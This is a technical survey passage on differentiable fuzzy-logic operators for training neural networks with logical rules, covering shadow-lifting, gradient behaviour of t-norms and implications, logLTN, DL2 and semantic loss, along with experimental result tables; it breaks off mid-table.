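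The traditional AND for these scores is the minimum, which can stay the same when one requirement improves. If two requirements both score 1 and the robot improves one of them to 1.1, the minimum is still 1. Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore proposed a property called shadow-lifting, which requires that when all the terms have the same nonzero value, raising any one of them should raise the value of the conjunction.

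They argue that an AND with shadow-lifting cannot be both idempotent and associative. Associativity and idempotence allow duplicates to merge, so for a small positive ε, the scores (1, 1, 1 + ε) and (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε) both reduce to (1, 1 + ε) and must have the same conjunction. But compared with (1, 1, 1), the first list improves one term and the second improves two. If the AND is smooth at (1, 1, 1), shadow-lifting makes the second gain about twice the first, so the results cannot be equal.

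Ślusarz and colleagues reported that the proof fails in their more general setting, and left the claim as a conjecture. The claim does hold for t-norms, because the minimum is the only idempotent t-norm and it does not have shadow-lifting.

An AND also can't be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Varnai and Dimarogonas want an AND to be sound, meaning that its score is negative exactly when some requirement fails. If one term stays at a positive value y while the other passes through 0, the score must change sign there, so a continuous AND gives 0 for (0, y), however large y is. Raising either term alone from (0, 0) therefore has no effect. If the AND were smooth at (0, 0), raising both terms by a tiny ε would change the score by much less than ε, but idempotence requires the score to be ε.

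Their own operator is not associative, and it is not smooth at a few points. When all the scores are positive, it is a weighted average in which the smallest score, m, has weight 1 and any other score a has weight e^(−ν(a − m)/m). The parameter ν sets how quickly the weights fall. With ν = 3, the value they used, raising the second term of "1 and 1" to 1.5 raises the conjunction from 1 to 1.09. Raising that term further, to 2, lowers the conjunction to 1.05 because the larger score gets a much smaller weight, so the operator is not monotone either. Grouping also changes the result, since "(1 and 1) and 2" gives 1.05 while "1 and (1 and 2)" gives 1.02.

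The tests used a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions, with 25 runs for each setting. They compared the operator with the minimum and with an earlier operator based on averages, which also has shadow-lifting. The table shows how often each operator led to a solution the robot could physically carry out. "Guidance" is a controller that steers the robot's early attempts.

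| | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Earlier averaging operator | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| New operator | 60% | 100% | 100% |

In successful runs, the new operator met the requirements 20 to 25% sooner than the minimum, but without guidance the minimum found a workable solution more often. The averaging operator did worst throughout, so shadow-lifting alone is not enough. The experiment covered only one task, and its learning method tried random variations instead of following a gradient, which limits how far the result applies to logic penalties.

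### Which operators have which properties

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, compared seven logics using Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. This exposed mistakes in earlier proofs on paper. For example, some comparisons between numbers had not been scaled correctly to stay between 0 and 1. The original proof that Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator has shadow-lifting covered only one of two cases, and Affeldt and colleagues proved the other.

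The table combines their results with those of Ślusarz and colleagues. DL2, a system from 2019, gives each statement a loss, where 0 means true, and defines AND as addition.

| AND | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | yes | no | yes |

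A "yes" for shadow-lifting means only that the slope is above zero. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, an earlier version from 2024, shows that the slope is always 1 for DL2 and p^(n−1) for a product of n terms that all equal p. For ten terms at 0.5, the product's slope is only about 0.002. Taking the logarithm removes this weakness because it turns the product into a sum.

As the parameter ν grows, Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator approaches the minimum, which is associative but lacks shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues describe ν as a possible way to switch between the two properties. They consider the product and DL2 the promising choices for people who want shadow-lifting together with a well-behaved algebra and a sound system of proof.

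### What a lost law costs in training

When a classical tautology is not always fully true under soft logic, training on it can change a network's outputs without teaching the network anything. For example, the rule "if x is a friend of y, then y is a friend of x" might be applied to every pair of people, including each person paired with themselves. For those pairs, the rule becomes "A implies A". Under S-Product, its truth degree is 1 − a + a², where a is the truth degree of A. This is lowest at a = 0.5, so training pushes the network towards a firm yes or no on whether Ann is her own friend, although the rule has no bearing on that question. Leaving out such pairs solves the problem.

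Keeping the law of excluded middle can also cause problems. The Łukasiewicz OR always gives "raven or not raven" a truth degree of 1. When "raven" has a degree of 0.5, so does "not raven", and "raven or crow" with 0.5 each has the same inputs, so it also gets 1. The penalty is then zero, and training doesn't push the network to settle which bird it is. The product OR gives 0.75, so some pressure remains.

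Without idempotence, repeating a statement can change the result. Affeldt and colleagues note that duplicated data can then shift the training. This is harmful when the repetition is accidental, for instance when two people add the same rule to a large collection. With labelled examples, people usually want repetition to count, as it does in cross-entropy, which counts a repeated example twice. Losing idempotence does little harm when a designer writes each rule once and tunes its weight on held-out data.

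An AND that isn't associative is safe as long as the program always combines the whole list of statements in one step. But if someone groups the rules into modules and then combines the modules, the grouping changes the loss.

All these effects shrink as the network becomes confident, because the relaxations agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1. At a truth degree of 0.99, "P and P" scores 0.98 under the product, and "A implies A" scores 0.99 under S-Product. The consistency measure gives every truth degree equal weight, so it describes an undecided network better than a trained one. It is also a poor predictor of which operators train well. Łukasiewicz preserves tautologies best, but networks trained with it were the least accurate in the same paper's digit experiments.

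## Which soft operators give a network a useful learning signal?

Operators that preserve the laws of logic can still train a network badly, because gradient descent depends on their slopes. To correct one of the network's outputs, the training program multiplies the slopes of the operators along each path from that output to the final truth degree. If any slope on a path is zero, the output gets no correction through that path.

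Van Krieken and colleagues check operators for two faults. An operator has a vanishing derivative if its slope is zero over a range of inputs. It is single-passing if at most one of its inputs has a nonzero slope at a time. They prove that a combination of single-passing operators is also single-passing, so a rule that uses only Gödel operators corrects at most one value per step, even if it covers a thousand pictures. Rinaldi and Serafini list a third fault, the exploding gradient, in which a slope grows without limit as a truth degree approaches 0 or 1. Such a steep slope can cause a step large enough to undo earlier learning.

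### "For all" and long conjunctions

A Łukasiewicz AND equals 0 when the amounts by which its statements fall short of 1 add up to 1 or more. Ten statements at 0.85 fall short by a total of 1.5. Raising one of them to 1 still leaves a total of 1.35, so the result stays at 0 and every slope is zero. The ten statements get a learning signal only if their average is above 0.9.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove that an n-part Łukasiewicz AND has a nonzero slope on only 1/n! of its possible inputs. The slope is nonzero only when the amounts by which the truth values fall short of 1 add up to less than 1. This holds for half of the possible inputs with two statements, one sixth with three, and 1 in 3,628,800 with ten. An untrained network gives almost every statement a truth value well between 0 and 1, so it starts in the flat region and stays there because it gets no gradient.

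Designers can run into this problem without choosing a t-norm. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) shows that a matrix formula for checking whether a rule's conditions hold is equivalent to the Łukasiewicz AND. A rule whose three conditions each have a truth value of 0.6 therefore counts as completely unsatisfied, and its conditions get no gradient.

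The Gödel "for all" corrects only the instance with the lowest truth degree, so it is a poor choice for rules with exceptions. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a raven painted red. If the network correctly classifies it as a red raven, that picture breaks the rule "all ravens are black" the most, so it receives the whole correction.

The product operator gives tiny slopes when many statements are uncertain, unless the loss uses the product's logarithm. The slope for a statement with truth degree x is then 1/x, regardless of the other statements. A statement at 0.9 gets a slope of about 1.1 and one at 0.1 gets a slope of 10, so the least true statements get the largest corrections. The slope grows without limit as x approaches 0, so programs need a safeguard there.

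The Yager operators lie between Łukasiewicz and Gödel. Their AND is

max(0, 1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p)),

which is the Łukasiewicz AND when p is 1 and approaches the minimum as p grows. With p = 2, it has a nonzero slope on 79% of inputs for two statements, but on only about 0.25% for ten. Taking out the cut-off at 0 and averaging the shortfalls gives the "for all" of Logic Tensor Networks, which has no flat region.

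### AND and OR inside a rule

An AND inside a rule usually has only two or three inputs, so flat regions matter less. With two inputs, the Łukasiewicz AND is flat for half of the possible input values. The product AND is never flat over a whole region, but its slopes are not in proportion to how false the conjunction is. If two statements both have a truth value of 0.1, their conjunction is almost completely false, yet the slope for each is only 0.1. The product OR has more sensible slopes. The slope for each statement is 1 minus the other's truth value, so a statement gets a large correction when the alternative is unlikely.

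The Gödel operators have strong slopes, but the slopes can switch abruptly from one statement to another. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)" might start with A at 0.4, B at 0.2 and C at 0.1. The first bracket is 0.4 and the second is 0.6, so training raises A to increase the first. Once A passes 0.5, the second bracket is lower and training reduces A. A moves back and forth around 0.5 while B and C do not change, even though the formula would be fully true if A and C were both 1. Van Krieken and colleagues found that gradient descent fully satisfied this formula from 88.8% of random starting points.

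### Which side of an implication to correct

Suppose a network gives a picture 0.8 for "raven" and 0.3 for "black", which breaks the rule that ravens are black. Training can lower "raven", raise "black" or do both. The table shows the slope of each implication for this picture and for a second one with 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black". A negative slope means training lowers the output.

| Implication | Raven (at 0.8) | Black (at 0.3) | Raven (at 0.1) | Black (at 0) |
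|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Reichenbach | −0.7 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Gödel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goguen | −0.47 | 1.25 | 0 | 10 |
| Łukasiewicz | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The Reichenbach slopes follow ordinary reasoning. The slope for "black" equals the truth degree of "raven", so high confidence in "raven" pushes "black" up. The slope for "raven" is the truth degree of "black" minus 1, so a picture that is clearly not black pushes "raven" down. A logarithmic loss divides both slopes by the rule's truth degree, here 0.44, which gives −1.59 for "raven" and 1.82 for "black" and keeps their ratio the same.

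When a network reports a raven that isn't black, it may have misjudged the colour, the bird or both, or it may have found a real exception. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that it has usually misjudged the bird, because the world contains far more non-black things that are not ravens than ravens. The right correction is then usually to lower the network's confidence in the antecedent (the "if" part of "if it is a raven, it is black").

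The imbalance is easy to count for the rule "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit", applied to random pairs of digit images. Both images show a zero in about 1% of pairs, so lowering the antecedent is right for the other 99%. The images show the same digit in about 10% of pairs, so raising the consequent (the "then" part) is wrong for the other 90%.

The truth degree of the rule does not reflect this imbalance. It is the same whether the network labels its inputs as a thousand black ravens and one white raven or as a thousand white swans and one white raven. The researchers connect this to the raven paradox, which Carl Hempel described in 1945. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white swan seems to count as evidence about the colour of ravens.

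By this argument, the Gödel implication is a bad choice because it never lowers the antecedent. The Goguen implication is worse for the second picture in the table, where the slope for "black" is 10 even though the network is fairly sure that the picture shows neither a raven nor anything black. The Łukasiewicz implication always corrects the antecedent and the consequent equally.

Reichenbach has weaknesses too. If "raven" starts at 0.6 and "black" at 0.5, following the gradient raises "black" to 1 and lowers "raven" to about 0.3. The possibility of a raven has made the network fully confident in "black", even though its confidence in "raven" has fallen by about half. Lowering antecedents can also go too far, because a network can satisfy a rule by making its condition false for every input.

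### The sigmoidal implication

If a picture has 0 for both "raven" and "black", the Reichenbach implication for the raven rule is fully true, but its slope with respect to "raven" is still −1. Most pictures are like this, so they can supply most of the gradient even though the network has almost nothing left to learn from them.

Van Krieken and colleagues designed the sigmoidal implication to reduce this effect. It passes the truth degree I of an ordinary implication through an S-shaped curve:

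((1 + e^(s/2)) × σ(s(I − 1/2)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1)

Here σ is the sigmoid function and s sets how steep the curve is. The outer terms rescale the result so that 0 stays 0 and 1 stays 1. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. With s = 9, the value the researchers used most, the curve multiplies the slopes by 2.3 when I is 0.5 and by 0.1 when I is 0 or 1.

For the picture with 0.8 for "raven" and 0.3 for "black", the curve changes the Reichenbach slopes from −0.7 and 0.8 to −1.50 and 1.71. For a picture with 0 for both, it shrinks the slope for "raven" from −1 to −0.1. The curve multiplies both slopes of a picture by the same factor, so the same side of the rule still gets the larger correction. However, it gives more weight to pictures about which the network is undecided, relative to the others.

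### A test with few labels

Van Krieken and colleagues tested the operators on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They kept the labels for 1% of the images and used the rest unlabelled. A network trained only on the labelled images recognised 95.2% of the test digits, with a spread of about 0.2 points.

In the main task, the network learned to identify digits and to judge whether two images show the same digit. The rules connected the two outputs, for example by stating that if one image shows a zero and a second image shows the same digit, the second also shows a zero. Training on the labelled images always used cross-entropy for both outputs, so the choice of soft operators affected only the loss from the rules.

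Each run in the first set used operators from a single family, with S-implications. Another set replaced each family's "for all" operator with the logarithmic product or with the generalised mean from Logic Tensor Networks. The table shows the percentage of digits that the network recognised.

| Family | Its own "for all" | A shared "for all" |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 96.5 | 96.7 to 97.0 |
| Gödel | 95.3 | 96.2 to 96.3 |
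| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 96.6 to 96.9 |

When each set of operators used its own "for all", only the product operators clearly beat training on labels alone. When they shared the same "for all", the gap between the product and Łukasiewicz operators almost disappeared, so most of the product operators' advantage came from their logarithmic "for all" and not from their AND, OR or implication. The comparison has two weaknesses. In the runs with separate "for all" operators, the product runs used a penalty weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1. The runs with a shared "for all" also used a different optimiser, the procedure that sets the size of each training step.

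The researchers then changed one operator at a time. Among the implications, Reichenbach and its sigmoidal version both reached 96.3%, Łukasiewicz 96.0% and Kleene-Dienes 95.7%. Goguen reached 93.6% and Gödel 90.5%, which is worse than using no rules. Under plain gradient descent, which does not adapt its step sizes, the sigmoidal version did best at 97.3%, followed by Łukasiewicz at 97.0% and Reichenbach at 96.9%.

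The paper attributes Gödel's low score to its missing slope for the antecedent, since its slope for the consequent is the same as Łukasiewicz's. But the consequent slopes also differ once "for all" takes logarithms. If the antecedent is at 0.1 and the consequent at 0.01, the slope for the consequent becomes 100 with Gödel and 1.1 with Łukasiewicz. Gödel's large wrong corrections to the consequent may have done as much damage as the lack of correct ones to the antecedent.

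A second task had rules about pairs of digits that add up to 9, with "there exists", AND and OR. For every image, some other image had to complete the sum, and a pair that added up to 9 had to be a zero and a nine, or a one and an eight, and so on. A network with product operators throughout recognised 96.1% of digits. The researchers then tried a mixed set, with a logarithmic "for all", a generalised mean for "there exists" and the sigmoidal implication, and changed only AND and OR:

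| AND and OR | Digits recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 97.0 |
| Yager, p = 1.5 | 97.0 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 96.8 |
| Yager, p = 20 | 94.9 |
| Gödel | 20.4 |
| Product | 20.3 |

The product AND and OR appeared in both a good set of operators and a disastrous one. The disastrous set reached only 20%, so adding the rules had undone most of what the network could learn from the labels. The researchers note that the failed runs put a larger share of the correction on consequents, but the Yager operators with p = 20 put an even larger share there and still reached 94.9%. The cause remains unclear, but the result shows that an operator's score in one combination is a poor guide to its score in another.

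Van Krieken and colleagues recommend S-implications over R-implications, and the logarithmic product as the operator for "for all". They also counted how often each correction was right, but some of those figures differ between the paper's text and its tables, so the accuracies it reports are safer evidence.

### Digit sums and sentence chunks

Medina Grespan and colleagues reached a different conclusion about implications in their digit experiment. They trained one network to predict sums and another to predict products, without any labelled sums or products, using rules that covered 5,000 unlabelled pairs of images. The table shows percentage accuracy for two sizes of the labelled digit set. The arithmetic columns give the average for the sum and product networks.

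| Relaxation | Digits, 1,000 labels | Digits, 25,000 labels | Arithmetic, 1,000 labels | Arithmetic, 25,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Gödel | 95.0 | 97.7 | 87.3 | 91.5 |
| S-Product | 95.1 | 99.0 | 76.9 | 90.1 |
| R-Product | 96.3 | 99.2 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.8 | 99.1 | 75.9 | 82.3 |

S-Product uses the Reichenbach implication and R-Product uses Goguen, but they are otherwise identical. With 1,000 labels, R-Product scored 11 points higher on arithmetic.

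Neither the Łukasiewicz nor the Gödel operators could train the networks unaided, so their rows are not pure tests of those operators. The Łukasiewicz AND gave almost no gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a sum of the truth degrees, which removes the flat region. With the Gödel operators, training was unstable and accuracy was low, so the researchers took the minimum over small batches instead of the whole data set and started with up to ten passes through the data using R-Product.

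Even then, the Gödel version pushed the digit network towards low scores for every digit, which satisfies the rules by making their conditions false. The researchers therefore froze the digit network after the R-Product phase, so the digit accuracies in the S-Gödel row come from training with R-Product.

With only 1,000 unlabelled pairs and 1,000 labelled digits, S-Gödel did better than R-Product, reaching 62.7% accuracy on arithmetic compared with 53.3%. A simpler method also did slightly better than training all three networks together. It trains the digit network first, uses that network's answers to label the pairs, and then trains the arithmetic networks on those labels. With 5,000 labelled digits and the product operators, this raised arithmetic accuracy from 90.8% to 92.2%. The simpler method needs no soft implication, but it works only when the rule determines the missing label exactly.

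The second experiment was text chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases. In "John is playing in the park", "John" begins a noun phrase. The rules excluded impossible sequences, such as the start of a noun phrase followed directly by the continuation of a verb phrase. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 here, combines the share of predicted phrases that are right with the share of true phrases the network finds.

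| Relaxation | 10% of labels | 10% of labels and rules | All labels | All labels and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Gödel | 70.29 | 70.81 | 85.33 | 85.49 |
| S-Product | 79.46 | 79.71 | 89.18 | 89.19 |
| R-Product | 79.46 | 80.14 | 89.18 | 89.75 |
| Łukasiewicz | 76.50 | 76.80 | 87.25 | 87.59 |

Most of the gap between the families exists even without the rules. Medina Grespan and colleagues encode the labels with the same operators as the rules, so the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks learned from a different loss than cross-entropy. The product's 9-point lead over Gödel is therefore weak evidence about how well each family learns from rules. Comparing the two product versions is more useful. With all the labels, the rules added 0.57 points under Goguen and 0.01 under Reichenbach.

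### Why the two studies disagree

Each study compares Reichenbach with Goguen while changing little else, but they get opposite results. Differences in how the studies treat labels cannot explain this, because both train with cross-entropy when they use the product operators.

A better explanation is that the rules in the arithmetic task have an antecedent about digits, which the network learns from labels, and a consequent about sums, which have no labels. Suppose the digit network gives 0.9 to "3 and 4", and the sum network gives 0.1 to "7". With a logarithmic loss, Reichenbach raises the sum's probability and lowers the antecedent's with equal slopes of 4.7. Goguen mainly trains the sum network, raising the sum's probability with a slope of 10 and lowering the antecedent's with a slope of only 1.1.

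In van Krieken and colleagues' task, both sides of the rule are usually false for a pair of images. If the antecedent "both show a zero" has a truth value of 0.02 and the consequent "same digit" has a value of 0.01, the Goguen implication raises "same digit" with a slope of 100, which is a large push in the wrong direction. The Reichenbach implication raises it with a slope of 0.02 and lowers the antecedent with a slope of 1.

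This suggests choosing Goguen when the antecedent is reliable and the consequent has no labels, and Reichenbach when both sides are uncertain and usually false. This is an inference, because neither study varied which side of a rule had labels while keeping everything else the same. In addition, Medina Grespan and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for each relaxation, while van Krieken and colleagues kept it at 10 when they compared implications.

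### Using logarithms throughout

The logarithmic product works well as a "for all", but it returns a logarithm, which an ordinary soft OR cannot take as input. This is a problem for formulas that join two "for all" statements with OR, such as "every picture is sharp, or every picture is bright". In logLTN, Badreddine and colleagues keep every truth degree as a logarithm, so any operator can take the output of any other.

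NOT is the first difficulty, because log(1 − a) fails when a is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. If a network produces a through a sigmoid with input x, then

log(1 − a) = log(a) − x.

For x = 40, the computer rounds a to 1 and the direct calculation gives minus infinity, while the formula on the right gives −40. The method uses this formula only for single statements, so the program first rewrites each rule to move every NOT inwards. This can lower a rule's truth degree but not raise it, so if training satisfies the rewritten rule, the original is at least as true.

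For OR and "there exists", the maximum is single-passing. A common smooth substitute, LogSumExp, can exceed the value for "true". At its simplest setting it adds the truth degrees, so two statements at 0.8 get 1.6, and in one experiment the truth degree of the whole set of rules reached about 150. Badreddine and colleagues use LogMeanExp instead:

(1/α) × log(average of aᵢ^α)

This is the logarithm of the generalised mean that Logic Tensor Networks use for "there exists", with α in place of p. For truth degrees of 0.8 and 0.2, it corresponds to a truth degree of 0.5 with α = 1, and 0.75 with α = 10. The result never exceeds the maximum and approaches it as α grows. Every statement gets part of the gradient, in proportion to aᵢ^α, so with α = 1 the two statements get 80% and 20%. The drawback is that "true or false" gets a truth degree below 1, such as 0.93 with α = 10. The researchers advise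 raising α during training, so that the gradient is spread over many candidates early and concentrated on the best later.

Replacing logLTN's smooth OR with a plain maximum, which passes the learning signal to only one input, can greatly lower accuracy and make it vary between runs. In one task, a network had to learn to read digits from the sums of two-digit numbers, without labels for the digits. With 1,500 examples, logLTN averaged 88.3% accuracy over five runs, with a spread of 0.8. With the plain maximum, it averaged 48.4%, with a spread of 37, so some runs learned the task and others failed.

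The older combination of product operators and a logarithmic "for all" reached 88.4% on the same task, so using logarithms throughout brought no gain there. It did help in the tests with several rules of different sizes.

### DL2 and the weight of the rule

Fischer and colleagues introduced DL2, which is not a fuzzy logic. Affeldt and colleagues describe comparisons between numbers as the core of its language. The loss for "x is at most y" is max(x − y, 0), which is zero when the comparison holds. The loss for OR is the product of its parts' losses, so it is zero if any part is true. DL2 treats "if A then C" as "not A, or C", and replaces a negated comparison with the opposite comparison.

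A picture that scores 0.5 for car, 0.2 for truck and 0.3 for dog breaks the rule "if the score for car is at least 0.1, the score for truck is at least the score for dog". The rule would hold if the car score were below 0.1 or the truck score were at least 0.3. The car score is 0.4 too high and the truck score is 0.1 too low, and the loss is the product of these gaps, 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Raising the truck score lowers the loss at a rate of 0.4, while lowering the car score lowers it at a rate of only 0.1, so training mainly corrects the consequent.

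Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) compared DL2 with fuzzy logics in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*. To give the fuzzy logics a truth degree for "x is at most y", they divided the violation by the size of the numbers. The fuzzy logics therefore treat "21 is at most 20" and "21,000 is at most 20,000" as equally false, whereas DL2 gives the second statement a loss a thousand times larger.

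The researchers trained image classifiers on part of each data set, made 10% of the labels wrong, and added rules like the one about cars and trucks. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-10 contains pictures of animals and vehicles. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, the percentage of cases that satisfied the rules, and the penalty weight λ they chose.

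| Implication | Fashion: labels | Fashion: rules | λ | CIFAR: labels | CIFAR: rules | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 77.6 | 84.3 | – | 79.1 | 48.7 | – |
| DL2 | 77.9 | 89.2 | 0.6 | 78.6 | 52.2 | 0.4 |
| Kleene-Dienes | 75.4 | 80.6 | 0.8 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 0.6 |
| Reichenbach | 76.8 | 92.6 | 0.8 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 0.8 |
| Gödel | 63.5 | 91.3 | 3.0 | 77.7 | 81.6 | 1.2 |
| Goguen | 67.3 | 95.5 | 3.0 | 74.8 | 88.7 | 10.0 |
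| Łukasiewicz | 64.6 | 97.3 | 4.0 | 76.1 | 87.8 | 6.0 |

Reichenbach combined high accuracy with a large gain in rule satisfaction, consistent with the findings of van Krieken and colleagues. The sigmoidal version performed similarly, with 78.3% of labels correct and 80.9% of rules satisfied on CIFAR-10. Goguen and Łukasiewicz satisfied the rules more often but lost accuracy, especially on Fashion-MNIST. Their penalty weights were also several times larger, so the table partly compares strong penalties with weak ones.

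Flinkow and colleagues warn that a badly chosen weight on the logic loss can make an operator with poor slopes, such as the Gödel implication, beat one with good slopes. They chose each weight by repeating the full training with values from 0 to 10, which they consider too computationally demanding for real use. Shorter training runs did not reliably predict the best weight, and accuracy rose and fell irregularly as the weight changed.

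A separate test on traffic signs compared versions of AND. The rule required the total probability of each group of similar signs, such as speed limits, to be close to 0 or close to 1. A network trained without the rule satisfied it 50% of the time. Training with the rule raised this to between 74% and 78%, depending on the AND used. Product and DL2 have the shadow-lifting property (improving any one part of the AND improves the whole), but they had no clear advantage. The network trained with Łukasiewicz, which lacks this property, satisfied the rule most often, at 78.4%, but had the lowest accuracy on the signs.

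The same three researchers revised the experiment in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints* (2024) to make the comparison fairer. In the method that Flinkow and colleagues described in 2025, the program searches the inputs a rule covers for the one that breaks the rule most, then trains the network on that counterexample. The weights of the label loss and the rule loss add up to 1, so increasing one decreases the other.

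### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly supports the product over the other two common t-norms. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) found that the product generally performed best among the fuzzy options. It also found that flat regions do much less harm when logic is only an extra loss term, because the network still gets a signal from its direct predictions. Flat regions matter most when the network's only training signal passes through the logic.

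*Time to Reason* (2026) tested rules about sequences, such as "this always holds" and "this eventually happens". "Always" is an AND over every moment, so a long sequence produces a long conjunction. The product gives nearly every moment some gradient, whereas Gödel gives it to only one observation. Learning with Gödel therefore depends on which observation that is, and its results became worse and more variable as the formulas grew more complex.

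*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) compared fuzzy logics with DL2, a logic based on Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator, and a new logic of its own. The fuzzy logics consistently did worse than the other three, all of which have shadow-lifting. In the 2023 image tests, by contrast, networks trained with most fuzzy implications satisfied the rules far more often than those trained with DL2 on CIFAR-10. According to the paper, part of the gap may arise because the logics score truth on different numerical ranges. Shadow-lifting cannot explain the whole ranking, since the logic based on Varnai and Dimarogonas's operator has it and still did worse than the new logic.

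## Is it better to compute the exact probability that a rule holds?

Soft operators compute a rule's truth degree from the truth degrees of its parts, so two wordings of the same rule can get different penalties. If the network's outputs are probabilities, a program can instead compute the probability that the whole rule holds. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, introduced semantic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

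### Adding up the states that satisfy a rule

Suppose a network gives a picture 0.6 for "raven", 0.3 for "crow" and 0.2 for "swan", and the rule is that exactly one of the three is true. Three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, or states. Semantic loss treats the outputs as the probabilities of independent events, like tosses of three biased coins, so the probability of a state is a product of three numbers. Three states satisfy the rule:

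| True statement | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.336 |
| Crow | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.096 |
| Swan | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.056 |

They add up to 0.488, so the semantic loss is −ln(0.488) = 0.72. For any rule, the formula is

semantic loss = −ln(sum, over the states that satisfy the rule, of the product of pᵢ for each true statement and 1 − pᵢ for each false one).

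Logicians call a state that satisfies a formula a "model" of it, so the sum inside the logarithm has the name weighted model count.

With the product t-norm, the result depends on how the rule is worded. This rule is commonly written as four clauses, one requiring at least one statement to be true and three ruling out each pair being true together. The clauses have truth degrees of 0.776, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.94, which multiply to 0.526, a loss of 0.64. Writing the rule as a list of the three allowed cases, joined by the product OR, gives 0.433 and a loss of 0.84. Neither value is the true probability, because the product operators treat the parts of the rule as independent although they share statements. The weighted model count doesn't change with the wording, because it depends only on which states satisfy the rule.

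The two methods agree when each statement appears only once in the rule, so the exact method adds nothing for a single simple implication. For "if raven, then black" with outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the exact probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, the same as the Reichenbach value.

For "exactly one of three", the slopes of the semantic loss are −0.37 for "raven", 0.49 for "crow" and 0.53 for "swan", so a gradient step raises the highest output and lowers the other two. The four-clause product version moves the outputs in the same directions, with slopes of −0.13, 0.53 and 0.64. The Łukasiewicz operators give all four clauses a truth degree of 1, so the penalty and its slopes are zero. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they tested Łukasiewicz operators as a rival method. One wording of the rule always scored 1, the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and neither could train the network. They did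 not test the product operators.

### The uniqueness proof

Xu and colleagues also proved that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a set of axioms:

- Truth: a tautology has no loss.
- Monotonicity: if one rule implies another, the stricter rule has at least as large a loss.
- Identity: outputs that match a state exactly have no loss for that state.
- Label correspondence: the loss for a single statement is proportional to cross-entropy.
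- Symmetry: renaming the statements, or swapping true and false throughout, changes nothing.
- Additive independence: if two rules share no statements, the loss for both together is the sum of their losses.
- Exponential additivity: for some constant K, if two rules cannot both hold, K^(−loss) for "one or the other" is the sum of K^(−loss) for each.

By monotonicity, equivalent rules have the same loss however they are worded, because each implies the other. Label correspondence, symmetry and additive independence then determine that the loss of a complete state is the sum of the cross-entropies of its statements, which is minus the logarithm of the state's probability. Any rule is equivalent to a list of the states that satisfy it, joined by OR. No two states can hold at once, so their probabilities are added, by exponential additivity.

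The proof is less decisive than it sounds because its axioms assume much of the conclusion. Exponential additivity requires the loss to behave like the logarithm of a probability, and additive independence requires the outputs to be independent. A designer who rejects either axiom need not accept the conclusion.

### Experiments with few labels and with complex answers

Xu and colleagues first tested semantic loss on image classification with few labels. The rule, which also applied to unlabelled images, was that every image belongs to exactly one class. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly. Ladder networks were then a leading method for learning from few labels.

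| Training | MNIST, 100 labels | MNIST, 1,000 labels | Fashion, 100 labels | Fashion, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.5 | 94.3 | 69.5 | 80.9 | 77.1 |
| With semantic loss | 98.4 | 98.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 81.8 |
| Ladder network | 98.9 | 99.2 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 79.6 |

The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results are averages over ten runs, but the CIFAR-10 results for semantic loss come from a single run. When all the MNIST labels were used, semantic loss made almost no difference to accuracy (99.36% with it, 99.34% without), because the network already satisfied the rule on nearly every picture.

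The rule doesn't describe what a seven or a shirt looks like, so it helps indirectly. With two classes, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy "exactly one" with probability 0.5, while 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy it with probability 0.82. The loss therefore rewards confident predictions, which moves the boundary between classes away from regions with many unlabelled pictures. A regulariser that rewards confidence without using any rule reached 96.3% accuracy on MNIST with 100 labels. It achieved about nine tenths of the gain from semantic loss, so logic accounts for only a small part of that gain.

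Logic matters more when the answer has many parts that must fit together. In one task, a network had to mark the connections on the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its connections removed. The rule required the marked connections to form a path between the points. In the other, the network saw how a person ranked six types of sushi and had to predict that person's ranking of four more. The rule required a valid ranking, with one item in each place. Every training example had a label.

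| Task | Training | Whole answer right (%) | Individual outputs right (%) | Rule satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | Labels only | 5.6 | 85.9 | 7.0 |
| Paths | With semantic loss | 28.5 | 83.1 | 69.9 |
| Sushi | Labels only | 1.0 | 75.8 | 2.7 |
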